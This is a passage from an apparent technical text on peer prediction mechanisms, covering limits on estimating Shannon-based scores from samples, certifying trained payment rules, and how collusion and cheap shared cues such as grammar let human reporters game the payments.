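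Both numbers come from a short argument. We replace $q$ with a mixture that draws from $p$ with probability $1/n$ and from $q$ otherwise. The divergence from $p$ to this mixture is at most $\ln n$. The probability that all $n$ samples from the mixture come from $q$ is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is at least a quarter when $n$ is 2 or more. If the method gave a bound above $\ln n$ with probability greater than $4\delta$ for the original pair, it would do so with probability greater than $\delta$ for the mixture, where any such bound is wrong.

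With 1,000 samples, the limit is 6.9 nats. Robertson and Koyejo's limit of 17 nats from 1,000 pairs is higher because it applies to a different kind of estimate. Both limits grow only with the logarithm of the sample size.

This affects how an operator can test a network under Shannon's measure. Suppose a network recognises every matched pair of reviews but also mistakes one mismatched pair in 22,000 for a match. The ideal score for a pair it classes as matched is 11, and honest reviewers then earn 10 nats on average. If a badly trained network gives the same pairs a score of 21, the penalty for each mismatched pair it mistakes for a match is about 485 million, so the true average payment is about −22,000. A test on 1,000 tasks has a 96 per cent chance of including no such mistake, in which case the operator sees an average payment of 21. An operator who used that test to choose between the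 two networks would almost always choose the badly trained one.

The ceiling from the first part of this section still holds for the true average, but it can't be seen in a small test. Total variation is easier to test because each payment lies between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent payments has a standard error of at most about 0.03.

Schoenebeck and Yu avoid the logarithmic limit by assuming that the ideal function belongs to a class of limited complexity. Deep networks still lack a bound, and one that covered Shannon's measure would also have to restrict the possible priors.

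### Certifying a trained payment rule

Curry and colleagues certified trained auction networks in 2020 by proving an upper limit on how much a bidder could gain from any lie. A network built from piecewise-linear units can be written as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for the state of each unit. For one set of bidders' true values, a solver can then find the most profitable false bid, or prove that no false bid gains more than a stated amount. The result applies only to that set of values.

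The equivalent check is much easier for a fixed payment table with only a few possible reports. Suppose the table pays 2 when both diners say "high" and 3 when both say "low". The operator knows only that a diner's belief that the other will say "high" is between 0.7 and 0.9 after a high impression and between 0.3 and 0.5 after a low one. The gain from lying is linear in this belief, so it is largest at an end of the range. After a high impression, the worst case is 0.7, where "high" pays 1.4 on average and "low" pays 0.9. After a low impression, the worst case is 0.5, where "low" pays 1.5 on average and "high" pays 1.0. Honesty therefore pays at least 0.5 more on average for every prior that gives beliefs in these ranges. With more answers, the operator would check the corners of each set of possible beliefs.

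Certifying one trained network isn't enough if the operator refits the function to the reports, because a lie can change which network the refitting produces. Under the pairing mechanism, the ceiling holds for any network, so the operator only has to verify that the scoring tasks are separate from the learning tasks and that the penalty goes through $\Phi^*$.

The operator can test part of the floor with data. Reporters who ignore their signals can't earn more than zero on average, so a clearly positive average on new tasks shows that reporters are earning more than they would by ignoring their signals. In the three-grade example, the average payment is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the operator would need about 2,000 independent payments to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the positive average at the 5 per cent significance level. The test doesn't show whether the reports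 describe the quality of the papers, because reviewers who agree on something else would also pass.

Nobody can list every possible written report, and a certificate would have to cover the unusual ones a dishonest reporter might write. It would also have to hold for the language model itself, including its behavior on texts nobody has submitted yet.

### Testing the assumptions

The multi-task proofs assume that the tasks are independent and look alike before anyone examines them. Suppose photographs come in folders. Half the folders contain 90 per cent dogs and half contain 10 per cent, and the operator takes the penalty tasks from different folders. Ann and Ben can see which kind of folder they have. If each labels 90 per cent of the photographs correctly, they agree on 82 per cent of them, and their answers to photographs from different folders match half the time. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh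 mechanism, they earn 0.32. If they instead give every photograph in a folder its usual label, they always agree and earn 0.50. Taking the penalty tasks from the same folder removes this advantage.

Most proofs also assume that each reporter uses the same strategy on every task. Suppose Ann and Ben see the eight photographs from the earlier table in the same order and both answer "yes", "no", "yes", "no" throughout. They agree on all eight, but only 24 of the 56 pairs of answers to different photographs match, so each earns 0.57, compared with 0.25 for their original reports. Separate random task orders, which Kong requires, prevent this because neither reporter then knows which photographs are at odd positions in the other's list.

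Zheng, Yu and Chen show that, for a single reporter with honest peers, the assumption can be made without loss of generality under a scoring mechanism. The mechanism pays for each report separately, so the reporter's best answer to one task doesn't depend on her answers to the others. If the operator also fits the scoring function to the reporter's own reports, the payments are no longer separate and this result doesn't apply directly.

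The pairing mechanism depends less on a shared prior than Miller and colleagues' original method does. Schoenebeck and Yu allow Ann and Ben to have different beliefs about the joint distribution. Ann needs to believe that the tasks are alike, that Ben is honest, and that the operator's method would learn well if her own beliefs were correct. The last condition can fail if the operator chose a class of functions that suits his prior but not Ann's.

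None of the proofs holds if reporters can communicate freely. Suppose the two reviewers toss a coin for each paper and both report "accept" or "reject" depending on the result. With the chi-squared scoring function that is ideal for honest reviewers, each earns 0.44 on average, eleven times the honest payment. If the operator refits the function to enough of their reports, each earns 1. They can raise this to 2 by using all three grades equally often. Learning makes this kind of collusion more profitable because refitting adapts the function to their coordinated reports. The ceiling doesn't apply to them because it assumes that each person's report depends only on her own signal and her own randomness.

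### Cheap signals

Reporters can achieve the same result without talking if they all notice the same easy cue, an objection Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised in 2016. Schoenebeck and Yu give the example of a grader who checks an assignment's grammar but not its correctness. Suppose half of the assignments contain obvious grammatical mistakes, unrelated to the quality of the answers. If all graders accept the well-written ones and reject the rest, their reports match perfectly, just as if they had tossed a shared coin. Random task orders don't help, because the cue is in the assignment itself.

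The objection is strongest when the operator can check some assignments, because adding peer prediction can then make things worse than checking alone. Suppose careful grading takes effort worth 0.1 per assignment, and a careful grader earns 1 more than a careless one on each assignment that the operator checks. Without any other payment, checking slightly more than 10 per cent of the assignments is enough to make careful grading worthwhile. If the operator adds the refitted chi-squared payment and everyone else grades by grammar, a grader who switches to careful grading also loses the 1 per assignment that she earned by agreeing with them. Her total loss is 1.1 per assignment, and even checking every assignment would make up only 1 of it.

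Xu and colleagues replied that the operator could keep checking 10 per cent of assignments if he can raise the reward for a checked assignment above 11. He could also lower the peer payment, but this would reduce its benefit when graders are careful.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium still holds. If the other graders judge correctness, a grader who reports grammar can't expect to earn anything, because her reports are unrelated to theirs. But the claim that honesty earns at least as much as any other strategy fails, because the graders have signals about both grammar and correctness, and the operator asked only about correctness.

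The operator could ask graders to report both grammar and correctness. Under Shannon's measure, two graders who report only grammar score $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If correctness is as hard to judge as the quality of the papers in the three-grade example, also reporting correctness raises their score to 0.71. Careful graders now score highest, but only by 0.02 more than the 0.69 they could get with almost no work.

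Kong and Schoenebeck's partial solution is to pay only for information beyond the low-effort signal, using *conditional mutual information*. In this example, it would reduce the payment for grammar to zero and leave 0.02 for correctness. The operator could then multiply all payments by a large number to compensate for the effort of careful grading without also paying for grammar. GSPPM does something similar for written reviews by putting the abstract in the prompt.

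But the operator has to know the cue and be able to observe it or ask for it. If he removes the reward for grammar, graders can still coordinate on the length of the assignment, and a network trained on their grades will learn to reward length instead.
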